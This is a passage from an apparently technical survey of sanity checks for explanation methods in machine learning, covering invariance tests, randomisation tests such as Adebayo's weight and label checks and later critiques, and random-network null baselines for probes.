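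$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

Both $f$ and $g$ output 1 at the input $(3, 1)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$. In $f$, the input to the last unit rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio of output change to input change is ½ and the attributions are $(1.5, -0.5)$. In $g$, the ratio is 1 for the last unit and ⅔ for the unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$, so the attributions are $(2, -1)$. Integrated Gradients gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for both.

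DeepLIFT nonetheless passes the ReLU rescaling test, because multiplying a unit's input and output by the same $c$ preserves the ratio of their changes. Reordering and duplicating units don't expose the fault either, so passing these tests is weaker evidence than it may appear. A thorough set of tests needs at least one rewrite that moves a constant or a ReLU to a different layer, as in the pair above.

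Decision trees provide a second counterexample, because path-dependent TreeSHAP can explain two trees differently even when they compute the same function. When a feature is unknown, the method follows both branches of a split and weights them by the share of training rows that took each one. Those shares depend on which split comes first. Suppose two yes/no features are both 1 in 40 of 100 training rows, both 0 in 40, and differ in the other 20, with 10 rows of each mixed kind. The model outputs 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. At the input $(1, 1)$, a tree that splits on $x_1$ first gives attributions of $(0.45, 0.15)$, and a tree that splits on $x_2$ first gives $(0.15, 0.45)$, although the function treats the features alike. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) proves that such reversals of rank can occur, and *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions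 using Trees* (2024) constructs two equivalent trees for which one feature's attribution has opposite signs.

Reference tables don't always make these distinctions. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) marks TreeSHAP as implementation invariant without qualification, but this is true only of the version that fills in unknown features from background rows. It also lists DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule as invariant in one table and conditionally invariant in another. The pair $f$ and $g$ contradicts the first entry.

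### Shifting the input by a constant

A tester can also change the data and the model together so that the changes cancel. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, add a constant vector $m$ to every input and subtract its effect from the first-layer bias. If a first-layer unit originally computes $w \cdot x + \beta$, the new bias is $\beta' = \beta - w \cdot m$, and the shifted input gives

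$$w \cdot (x + m) + \beta' = w \cdot x + w \cdot m + \beta - w \cdot m = w \cdot x + \beta$$

Every later layer receives the same numbers as before, so the output and its gradient with respect to the input don't change. Kindermans and colleagues require the explanation to stay the same as well, a property they call input invariance.

The first network had three layers of 1,024 ReLU units and was trained on MNIST, small images of handwritten digits, with black coded as 0 and white as 1. The input to the second network added $m = -1$ to every pixel, so black became −1 and white became 0. Both networks were 98.3% accurate.

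| Explainer | Same heat map after the shift? |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Guided Backpropagation, PatternNet | Yes |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | No |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | No |
| Integrated Gradients, black-image baseline | Yes |
| LRP | No |
| PatternAttribution | Yes |

SmoothGrad, which averages the explanations of many noisy copies of an input, passed or failed according to the explainer it was averaging.

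The failures occur because an image of zeros is white instead of black after the shift. For a linear model, an explanation method with a zero baseline would then divide all the credit among the black background pixels and give none to the white strokes of a digit.

One reply is that the baseline should move with the data. Let $f_2$ be the second network, so that $f_2(z + m) = f_1(z)$ for every $z$. If the input moves from $x$ to $x + m$ and the baseline from $b$ to $b + m$, their difference remains $x - b$, and the two networks have equal gradients at corresponding points on the line between baseline and input. Integrated Gradients therefore returns the same attributions, and the same argument applies to occlusion. The black-image baseline passed because Kindermans and colleagues defined it as the lowest pixel value in the data and computed it after the shift, so it moved with the data. Multiplying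 the gradient by the input assumes a baseline of zero, so the tester would have to replace the factor $x$ with $x - b$ before moving anything.

Kindermans and colleagues then added a faint drawing of a cat to every image, so the shift differed from pixel to pixel. The cat appeared in the heat maps of every attribution method they tried except PatternAttribution. The black-image baseline failed this time because a uniform image can't match such a shift. A black baseline with the cat added would have passed.

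The reply seems right as a defence of the formulas, because the failing runs measured the two networks against different reference images. But the practical risk remains that anyone who changes the preprocessing between two model versions and leaves a baseline of zeros in the code will recreate the failing set-up without noticing. In text or audio, the explanation may show no visible sign of the error. Moving the baseline makes the two explanations agree, but they will agree even if the original baseline was a poor choice.

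### Symmetries of the input

Some models give the same output when their input changes in a particular way. A classifier that recognises an abnormal heartbeat wherever it occurs in a recording is invariant to shifts in time. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) uses such invariances to test explanation methods. If the recording shifts by one second, a heat map should also shift by one second (equivariance), but a list of the most influential training examples should stay the same (invariance).

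For a set $G$ of symmetries $g$, an explanation $e(x)$ and a similarity measure $s$, their two scores are

$$\mathrm{Inv}(e, x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} s\big(e(gx),\, e(x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{Equiv}(e, x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} s\big(e(gx),\, g\,e(x)\big)$$

For numerical explanations, $s$ is the cosine similarity between two lists of scores. An explanation passes when $s = 1$, which means the lists are proportional.

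The model $x_1 + x_2$, for example, is invariant to swapping its features. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, occlusion gives $(1, 3)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ and $(3, 1)$ at the swapped input, as it should. With the baseline $(0, 2)$, it gives $(1, 1)$ at the original input and $(3, -1)$ at the swapped one, which have a cosine similarity of 0.45. Averaging this with the similarity of 1 for the unswapped input gives an equivariance score of 0.72. The score is below 1 because the baseline treats the features differently, even though the model and the code are correct.

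Crabbé and van der Schaar proved that gradient and perturbation methods are equivariant if every symmetry leaves the baseline unchanged and only rearranges features. They then tested explainers on models built to be exactly invariant, using data that included heart recordings, molecules, 3D shapes, film reviews and pictures of clothing. Gradient SHAP and Feature Permutation, which use random baselines, scored below 1. Methods that find influential training examples from the model's loss were always invariant, while those that use hidden layers were invariant only if the chosen layer was.

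If an explanation should be invariant, averaging the explainer's output over all the symmetries can repair an explainer that fails the test. When the set of symmetries is large, averaging over a random sample of them brings the invariance score close to 1.

The test is much harder to interpret when a model is only approximately invariant. In two image classifiers of this kind, Crabbé and van der Schaar found that the predictions stayed almost invariant throughout training while the gradients lost their equivariance. This is mathematically unsurprising, because adding $0.001 \sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its output by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by 1. A low score may therefore accurately reflect the model, so the tester can't conclude that the explanation method is at fault. Like other invariance tests, this one also has the weakness that a uniform heat map passes for every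 input.

### Checks with an exact answer

For explainers with the completeness property, the tester can add up the attributions and compare the total with $f(x) - f(b)$. With Integrated Gradients the total will be slightly off, because software replaces the integral with a sum over $K$ steps. For $f(x) = x^2$ between 0 and 1, taking the gradient at the end of each step gives a total of $1 + 1/K$ instead of 1, so the error is 0.05 with 20 steps and 0.025 with 40. *Causal Integrated Gradients* measured the same $1/K$ pattern for its own method on 100 synthetic features. A gap that keeps shrinking as $K$ grows is harmless, but one that levels off indicates a fault, such as using different baselines for the attributions and for $f(b)$.

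Individual scores can be wrong even when their total is right, so a stricter version of the check sets every feature except one to its baseline value. By completeness, the remaining feature must then receive the whole output difference, and Integrated Gradients and occlusion must both give every other feature a score of zero. Repeating this for each feature takes little time, works for any model, and would catch the wrongly ordered feature names that the earlier checks missed.

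A linear model tests all features at once, since occlusion and Integrated Gradients should both return $w_j(x_j - b_j)$ for a feature with weight $w_j$, input $x_j$ and baseline $b_j$. The weights need to be distinct, because equal weights and a symmetric input would hide swapped features. With weights $(1, 10, 100)$, an input of ones and a baseline of zeros, the correct result is $(1, 10, 100)$, and any swap would be visible. If the software silently used a baseline of 0.5, it would return $(0.5, 5, 50)$.

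The last check adds a feature that the model provably ignores. The tester can guarantee this by wrapping the existing model in code that discards the extra column. Retraining with a column of random numbers isn't enough, because the new model may pick up chance patterns in it. Sundararajan and colleagues require the ignored feature's attribution to be zero, an axiom they call Sensitivity(b). Occlusion and Integrated Gradients must return exactly zero. LIME's random sampling may produce a small non-zero coefficient, which the tester can compare with LIME's noise floor.

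Some versions of SHAP fail this check even when the code is correct. SHAP's $v(S)$, the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known, has two common definitions. The marginal definition fills in the unknown features from the data regardless of the known ones, while the conditional definition uses only values that are plausible given the known ones. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent.

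Take the model $2x_1$, with two standardised Gaussian features whose correlation is 0.8, at the input $(1, 1)$. The average output is 0, and knowing $x_1$ brings it to 2. Under the marginal version, knowing $x_2$ alone leaves the expected output at 0, so the attributions are $(2, 0)$. Under the conditional version, knowing that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected value of $x_1$ to 0.8 and the expected output to 1.6. Averaging over the two orders gives

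$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(1.6 - 0) + (2 - 2)\big] = 0.8, \qquad \phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(2 - 0) + (2 - 1.6)\big] = 1.2$$

Each answer sums to 2. The conditional answer gives credit to $x_2$ because it carries information about the output, even though the model never reads it. That may be what a user wants to know, but it is a poor guide to what the model would do if $x_2$ changed. To check the code of a conditional explainer, the tester should make the ignored column independent of all the others, so that its correct credit is zero again.

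### Delta-Audit's five zero-difference pairs

Hemmat and Fatemi compared 45 pairs of models. In five pairs, the attribution changes summed exactly to the output change for every input, and the top-ten features matched perfectly. They describe these pairs as cosmetic or small changes and treat the exact sums as evidence that occlusion conserved the difference. But the settings of scikit-learn, the Python library they used, suggest that each of the five is one function fitted or queried in two ways.

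The first setting, gamma, controls how quickly a support vector machine's similarity measure falls off with distance. With $d$ features, the option "auto" sets gamma to $1/d$, and "scale" sets it to $1/(d \cdot \mathrm{Var}(X))$, where the variance is taken over all entries of the training data. Hemmat and Fatemi standardised every feature to mean 0 and variance 1, so the overall variance is 1 and the two options give the same gamma.

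The second setting is the number of features that a random forest considers at each split. The options are $\sqrt{d}$ and $\log_2 d$, both rounded down, where $d$ is the number of features in the data. The Wine data have 13 features, so $\sqrt{13} \approx 3.61$ and $\log_2 13 \approx 3.70$ both round down to 3. With the same seed, the two forests should be identical.

The third is the search method of a nearest-neighbour classifier. The options "auto" and "ball_tree" may organise the search differently, but both find the exact nearest neighbours, so the predictions are the same unless neighbours tie for the last place.

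If this derivation is right, it should also account for the pairs that did change.

| Setting | Breast Cancer (30 features) | Wine (13) | Digits (64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma: "scale" or "auto" | Same; **zero** | Same; not zero | About 1/61 or 1/64; not zero |
| Features per split: square root or log | 5 or 4; not zero | 3 or 3; **zero** | 8 or 6; not zero |
| Neighbour search: "auto" or "ball_tree" | Same; **zero** | Same; **zero** | Same; **zero** |

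Each cell gives the derived settings and then whether Hemmat and Fatemi list the pair among their five zeros. The Digits gamma pair differs because three of the 64 pixels are blank in every image. Standardising can't give a constant column a variance of 1, so the overall variance falls to about 61/64.

Eight of the nine cells fit. The exception is gamma on Wine, where the two options should coincide, but Hemmat and Fatemi report a coupling of 0.956 and count it among the large structural changes. Rounding is the most likely explanation. If the computed variance differs from 1 in the last digit, the two models would be almost identical, and rounding errors alone can produce a high coupling, as they can in an identical-model run. The size of the attribution change for this pair would show whether rounding is the cause. Rounding is less likely to affect the neighbour searches, because a five-neighbour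 vote changes only if an error changes which neighbours are nearest.

The five pairs are therefore best read as additional identical-model runs. The gamma and random-forest pairs involved fitting two models separately, so they also tested whether training with a fixed seed was repeatable.

Tests on models that compute the same function provide no evidence about small changes or about conservation. In these tests, $\sum_j \Delta\phi_j$ and $\Delta f$ are both zero for any deterministic explainer that satisfies implementation invariance, including one that ignores the model. The two quantities can differ when the function changes slightly. If model A is $\min(x_1, x_2)$ and model B is 1% larger everywhere, occlusion at $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline returns $(1, 1)$ for A and $(1.01, 1.01)$ for B. The attribution changes sum to 0.02, twice the output change of 0.01.

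## Randomised weights and labels as changes an explanation must register

Must-change tests can expose an explainer that ignores the model. Adebayo and colleagues devised two. One replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, and the other trains a second network on shuffled labels.

### Replacing the weights layer by layer

The tester first computes a heat map for each image on the trained network. The tester then replaces the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random draws and computes new maps for the same images and classes. In the cascading version, the tester goes on to randomise each lower layer in turn, down to the input, while the layers above stay random. In the independent version, the tester randomises a single layer and leaves the others at their trained values. After each step, the tester compares the new maps with the originals.

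In their 2018 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues mainly used Inception v3, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs, and randomised it in 17 steps. They also used a convolutional network and a fully connected one on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They measured similarity with Spearman correlation, SSIM and the correlation between histograms of gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges in each part of a picture. To calibrate these measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with noise, and every measure averaged within 0.002 of zero.

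| Explainer | How it builds the map | Result in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of the last convolutional layer's feature maps | Passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Product of the previous two maps | Failed |
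| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Gradients multiplied by the input | Outline of the input remained |

Adebayo and colleagues also tested explanations of a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. The network's Guided Backpropagation map looked almost the same after they randomised every weight.

### Why Guided Backpropagation barely changed

A network with one hidden layer is enough to show the difference between the gradient and Guided Backpropagation. Let $f(x) = \sum_k v_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k \cdot x)$, and add up only the units that are active for the input $x$:

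$$\text{gradient} = \sum_{k \text{ active}} v_k w_k, \qquad \text{Guided Backpropagation} = \sum_{k \text{ active}} \max(v_k, 0)\, w_k$$

Suppose the tester replaces the outgoing weights $v_k$ with random numbers centred on zero. About half the terms in the gradient change sign, and gradient maps from two independent draws have zero similarity on average. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative terms, so each active unit adds either nothing or a positive multiple of its incoming weights. Averaged over draws, the map is a positive multiple of $\sum_{k \text{ active}} w_k$, which doesn't depend on the learned $v_k$.

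The Guided Backpropagation map still resembles the image when the incoming weights are randomised as well. A unit is active only if $w_k \cdot x > 0$, so the weights of active units tend to point towards the image. If those weights are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, their average over active units is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\; x / \lVert x \rVert$, a faint copy of the input. The gradient cancels these copies because the $v_k$ have mixed signs, while Guided Backpropagation adds them up. For an image of 784 pixels and 1,250 active units, the cosine similarity between the map and the image is about 0.49, even though the weights are random.

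*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) examines why many of the other explainers that modify the backward pass fail the test.

Grad-CAM responds to the top layers because it keeps the signs of the gradients. If $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map of the last convolutional layer and $Z$ is the number of positions in it,

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

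Random top layers give the $\alpha_k$ new values, some with the opposite sign, and the result is a different mixture of feature maps.

### Edges and the outline of the input

Adebayo and colleagues extended their comparison with an edge detector by blanking out everything in an image except its edges and applying explanation methods to what remained. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much like those for the full image.

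They also showed how an untrained network can produce outlines. Their example slides one random 3×3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In a flat region they are all active or all inactive, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. At an edge only some are active, so the edge stands out. The plain gradient used here passed the test, so a visible outline alone doesn't prove that an explainer's output doesn't depend on the learned weights.

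Explainers that multiply by the input can also produce outlines through the multiplication itself. Suppose a black-and-white image has 20% white pixels, coded as 1, with black coded as 0, and is multiplied by two independent sets of random numbers. Both products are zero at every black pixel, so the Spearman correlation of their absolute values is about 0.98, even though the random numbers are unrelated. The average correlation of the signed values is zero. The choice between absolute and signed scores can therefore determine whether an explainer passes the randomisation test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a reanalysis by Sundararajan and Taly in which Integrated Gradients failed with absolute scores and passed with signed ones.

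Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect of the multiplier by running Integrated Gradients with and without the factor $x - b$. On an Inception image classifier, the version without the factor had roughly half the SSIM of the standard version as randomisation proceeded. On BERT, a transformer language model they fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, both versions changed almost completely, with a median cosine similarity near zero. Each word enters BERT as a long list of numbers, and the text explanation adds up the scores over that list. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute the difference to this sum, which lets positive and negative values cancel and so removes any pattern from the input.

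They conclude that attributions are more sensitive to randomisation for text than for images. Part of that difference may come from the measures, since they used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. Spearman correlation for the image maps fell to nearly zero after the first randomised layer, with or without the multiplier. Their advice to compare explanations with and without the multiplier is sound whether or not the measures contribute to the difference between text and images.

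### Training on shuffled labels

The second test randomises the training labels instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and trained each network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Accuracy on new images stayed at chance. They then compared explanations of the same test images for networks trained on the shuffled labels and networks trained on the true ones. An explainer that returns similar maps for both can't reveal what a network has learned about the labels.

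Some methods in the 2018 experiments also failed the label test. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated it on MNIST, the standard version of Integrated Gradients still showed the structure of the digit after label shuffling, while the maps without the multiplier looked random. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to models that locate objects in a picture. A smoothed form of Guided Backpropagation failed the weight test on one detector.

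A pass on the label test is hard to interpret because the two networks come from separate training runs, and Watson and colleagues found that a new seed alone can change the explanations. The tester should therefore also train two networks on the true labels with different seeds. A pass is evidence that the explanation depends on the labels only if the explanations differ more between the networks in the label test than between these two.

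### Why noisy maps score well

Researchers soon began to use the weight test to rank explainers, treating lower similarity after randomisation as a better result. Binder and colleagues found that this ranking conflicted with another common measure of quality. In 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the 30 regions that each explainer scored highest and recorded the fall in the model's prediction. Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP did much better on this measure than the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. But Guided Backpropagation did worse than those three on the weight test with SSIM.

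One cause is SSIM itself. If two maps are independent noise, their expected covariance is zero, and the second factor in the SSIM formula shrinks to

$$\frac{c_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + c_2}$$

With variances of 0.1 and $c_2 = 0.0009$, this is about 0.0045, so a map that contains no information gets a nearly perfect score. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the covariance isn't negative, no other kind of map has a lower expected value. The gradients of deep ReLU networks vary so erratically from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise, which gives them an advantage. An identical-model run doesn't expose this problem, because the gradient's noise repeats exactly when the weights and the input are the same.

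The other cause is that randomising the top layers leaves part of the network's computation intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no set of weights above them can make the output respond to it, so a faithful explanation should give that pixel a score near zero both before and after. Strong signals also tend to survive. Suppose one group of units has activations at least $K$ times as large as those of a second group, and the next layer has random Gaussian weights. When the first group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the second group contributes more is at most

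$$\frac12 - \frac1\pi \arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\text{size of second group}}{\text{size of first group}}}$$

For groups of equal size and $K = 5$, this is about 6%. It rises to 25% if the weaker group has 25 times as many units, so the effect is strongest when the weak units don't greatly outnumber the strong ones. Binder and colleagues randomised everything above layer 12 of the image network VGG-16. In LRP maps of a golf scene, the ball and flagstick stayed relevant and the grass stayed irrelevant.

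Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, preserve even more. In the model $10x_1 + v x_2$, where only $v$ is randomised, changing $v$ from 1 to −1 changes the occlusion attribution at $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline from $(10, 1)$ to $(10, -1)$. Both attributions are correct, and their cosine similarity is 0.98. Binder and colleagues saw the same effect in ResNet-34, which has skip connections. When they randomised one layer near the top, the new class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones, and the LRP maps barely changed.

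Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the blurring measure also has weaknesses, since it uses partly implausible images and its results depend on how the tester alters them. It also can't refute the 2018 criticism of Guided Backpropagation. Blurring an object's outline would lower the score of almost any classifier, so a map of outlines can do well on this measure while depending little on the particular model. Binder and colleagues draw a narrower and better supported conclusion, that the weight test can show whether randomisation affects an explanation but should not be used to rank two explainers that both pass.

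They also suggested that randomising from the bottom up would disrupt the network more thoroughly. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried this on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. In both orders, accuracy on ImageNet fell to about 0.1% after they randomised a single layer. But Guided Backpropagation and a variant of LRP, which had hardly changed in the top-down test, changed much more in the bottom-up test. This fits the formula for the one-hidden-layer network, where the Guided Backpropagation map depends far more on the lower weights $w_k$ than on the upper weights $v_k$.

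### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld located another part of the problem in the data. An MNIST image contains a digit and nothing else, so a trained network's correct heat map covers the digit. A random network may well highlight the digit too, because there is nothing else to respond to. The two maps then agree whatever the explainer is like. In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, since it determines both the trained model and the images that the tester explains. Yona and Greenfeld propose to average over tasks $t$, with $f_t$ as the model trained on task $t$ and $f'$ as a random one:

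$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[\phi(x; f_t) - \phi(x; f')\big]\, \Pr(t \mid x)$$

The original test uses only natural tasks. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial tasks in which they knew which part of the image held the evidence. In the first, they chose half of the MNIST images at random, deleted the bottom half of each, and trained a network to detect which images were damaged. Guided Backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks when applied to an ordinary digit. In the second, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit, each with 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label.

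The third task joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. A fine-tuned ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's maps covered both photographs.

These experiments refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is insensitive to the model in general. They don't overturn the finding that it is nearly insensitive to the top layers, because Yona and Greenfeld compared networks whose lower layers also differed. Yona and Greenfeld also show only example maps and don't report similarity scores over a test set. Both methods they tried passed the test, so they think that, when done carefully, it may be too weak to distinguish between the explainers in common use.

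### Two repairs from 2024

Hedström and colleagues proposed two new versions of the weight test. The first, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), reduces the advantage of noisy maps by averaging each explanation over $N$ slightly altered copies of the input before comparing:

$$q_{\text{smooth}} = \rho\!\left(\frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \phi(x + \eta_i; f),\; \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \phi(x + \eta_i; f')\right), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

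Here $\rho$ is a similarity measure such as SSIM and $f'$ is the randomised network. Hedström and colleagues recommend $N = 50$, since larger values changed the results little. As expected, averaging raised the similarity scores of gradient-based methods most and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between any two explainers narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap.

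The second version, Efficient MPRT, does without a similarity measure. It sorts a map's scores into $B$ bins of equal width, takes the share $p_b$ of pixels in each, and computes the entropy $\xi$, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. It then reports the relative rise after the tester has randomised the whole network:

$$\xi(\phi) = -\sum_{b=1}^B p_b \ln p_b, \qquad q_{\text{efficient}} = \frac{\xi(\phi(x; f')) - \xi(\phi(x; f))}{\xi(\phi(x; f))}$$

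If a trained network's map has 90% of its pixels in one bin and 10% in another, its entropy is 0.33. If the random network's map spreads evenly over four bins, its entropy is 1.39, and the score is about 3.3. Hedström and colleagues used 100 bins. A positive score counts in the explainer's favour because a random network is assumed to have nothing orderly to explain. This version needs only two explanations per image.

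However, Efficient MPRT measures whether randomisation makes a map more disordered, and it can miss other changes because entropy does not depend on which pixel has which score. For example, when the model $2x_1$ becomes $2x_2$, occlusion at $(1, 1)$ correctly changes from $(2, 0)$ to $(0, 2)$. Both maps have the same entropy, so Efficient MPRT returns 0, as it would if the map had not changed.

Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of the tests on a scale from 0 to 1. A reliable test's results should stay stable under slight perturbations of the inputs or the model and change under disruptive ones. Over 16 combinations of dataset, network and group of explainers, the average score was 0.65 for Efficient MPRT, 0.62 for Smooth MPRT and 0.61 for the original MPRT. Each new version scored higher than the original in 12 of the 16, but many of the differences were within one standard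 deviation, and no test scored above 0.74 in any combination.

As a further control, Hedström and colleagues included an "explainer" that returned random numbers. Efficient MPRT consistently ranked it lower than the original test did, though in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a form of LRP ranked even lower. Efficient MPRT also ranked Guided Backpropagation above the gradient, reversing the 2018 order. All the explainers changed to some degree after randomisation, so Hedström and colleagues concluded that they all pass the yes-or-no version of the test.

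### The test in 2025 and 2026

Papers that introduce new explainers still use the weight test, including in its original top-down form. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to HiT, an image transformer that shows how much each patch contributes. After cascading randomisation, the correlations with the original maps were below 0.5. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test does not establish this, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong regions.

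*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applied the test to an explainer for embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent its inputs. The explainer shows which parts of an image make its embedding similar to another's. For a picture of a bee compared with a fly, Spearman correlations in the top-down and bottom-up cascades ranged from −0.18 to 0.30. Randomising the fourth layer alone left a correlation of 0.92, so the explanation hardly changed. The method used 1,000 random masks in this example. If it draws new ones for each run, some of the change in the other cases could be sampling noise.

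SplitLRP, a method from *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), clearly fails the weight-randomisation test. The paper rewrites a network as the difference of two parts with only non-negative weights, and SplitLRP passes credit back through those parts. Randomising the last three layers of VGG-16 left SplitLRP's maps almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals and a HOG similarity of about 0.99. The non-negative weights are a plausible cause, because they prevent the cancellation that makes the gradient sensitive to the top layers.

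Even so, SplitLRP was competitive with standard LRP on VGG-16 when *Hidden Monotonicity* tested faithfulness by deleting the highest-scoring pixels. But on ResNet-18 it did worse than a random map on a similar test. For the first 5% of pixels, the area under the curve of the falling class score, where larger is better, was 0.056 for SplitLRP and 0.147 for random scores. The good result on VGG-16 thus did not carry over to ResNet-18, and the randomisation failure was a good reason to test the method further.

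### What a pass or a failure means

Passing the weight test shows that the explanation depends on the randomised weights, for the images and similarity measure used. Passing the label test shows that it depends on the training labels, provided the change exceeds the variation between seeds. Neither result shows that the explanation is right. An explainer that returned the gradient with every sign reversed would get the same Spearman and SSIM scores as the gradient, even though it would present evidence for a class as evidence against it. Sarpong and Commey call both checks necessary but not sufficient, and note that a method can pass them and still be uninformative for the task.

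The tests are also weak evidence of how sensitive an explainer is to realistic changes. Its explanations may change when a whole layer is randomised but fail to reflect the effect of a small update. Testers can study this by changing the weights in graded steps. The tests apply to input attributions, but random networks are also useful baselines for explanations of a model's internal parts.

Before counting an unchanged explanation against the explainer, the tester should check that the model's outputs changed, since a network with skip connections may behave much as before when only one layer is random. If the outputs did change, the tester should compare signed scores, remove any multiplication by the input, and randomise the whole network. An explanation that still stays the same is unsuitable for finding faults in the model if the task is one where a trained and a random network should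 rely on different parts of the input.

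## Random-network baselines for probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

An attribution scores a model's inputs, while probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits are meant to explain what happens inside the network. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers call these directions latents and hope that each stands for one concept. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly carries out one task.

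Explanations based on probes, sparse autoencoders or circuits usually come with a score, such as a probe's accuracy. A tester can run the full pipeline on a network that can't contain the claimed mechanism, normally one with random weights, and check whether the score stays high. Unlike the randomisation tests for attribution maps, this null test compares scores rather than the explanations themselves.

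*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 paper deliberately repeats the mistake by correlating the activations of a randomly initialised BERT with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences, and finds several correlations with p below 0.05. Among 200 unrelated measurements, about ten would pass that threshold by chance.

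Correcting for multiple tests removes those correlations, but it doesn't help when a random network scores well above chance for reasons other than luck. The tester then needs to compare the trained network with random ones.

### Ranking a trained network among random ones

The paper's test starts with the choice of a null family, such as the same architecture with new random weights. The tester computes a statistic $T$, such as probe accuracy, on the trained network, repeats the whole analysis on $B$ networks from the null family, and ranks the observed value among theirs:

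$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

If the trained network were another draw from the null family, every rank would be equally likely, so a p-value of 0.05 or less would occur at most 5% of the time. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which occurs when the trained network ranks above all $B$ random networks.

| Random networks that match or beat the trained one | p-value, B = 20 | p-value, B = 100 |
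|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/21 ≈ 0.048 | 1/101 ≈ 0.0099 |
| 1 | 2/21 ≈ 0.095 | 2/101 ≈ 0.020 |
| 4 | 5/21 ≈ 0.24 | 5/101 ≈ 0.0495 |
| 5 | 6/21 ≈ 0.29 | 6/101 ≈ 0.059 |

At the 5% level, the trained network has to beat all of the random networks if there are 20, but can lose to up to four if there are 100. Testing each layer separately makes the threshold stricter. For 12 layers, the Bonferroni correction divides it by 12, to about 0.0042. The p-value can't get that low with 100 random networks, and the tester would need at least 239. Using the accuracy of each network's best layer as the statistic requires fewer random networks, because it leaves only one test.

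Even when the null networks have entirely new weights, up to 5% of random networks would still pass a test at the 5% level. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore goes too far in claiming that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain with such null networks.

The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

| Task | Model | Against guessing | Against random networks |
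|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences | BERT | Every layer well above | No layer distinguishable |
| Part of speech, 500 sentences | BERT | Above, with a peak in the middle layers | Only the middle layers above |
| Latitude and longitude of place names | Pythia-160M | Well above, even for the embeddings alone | Final layers above |

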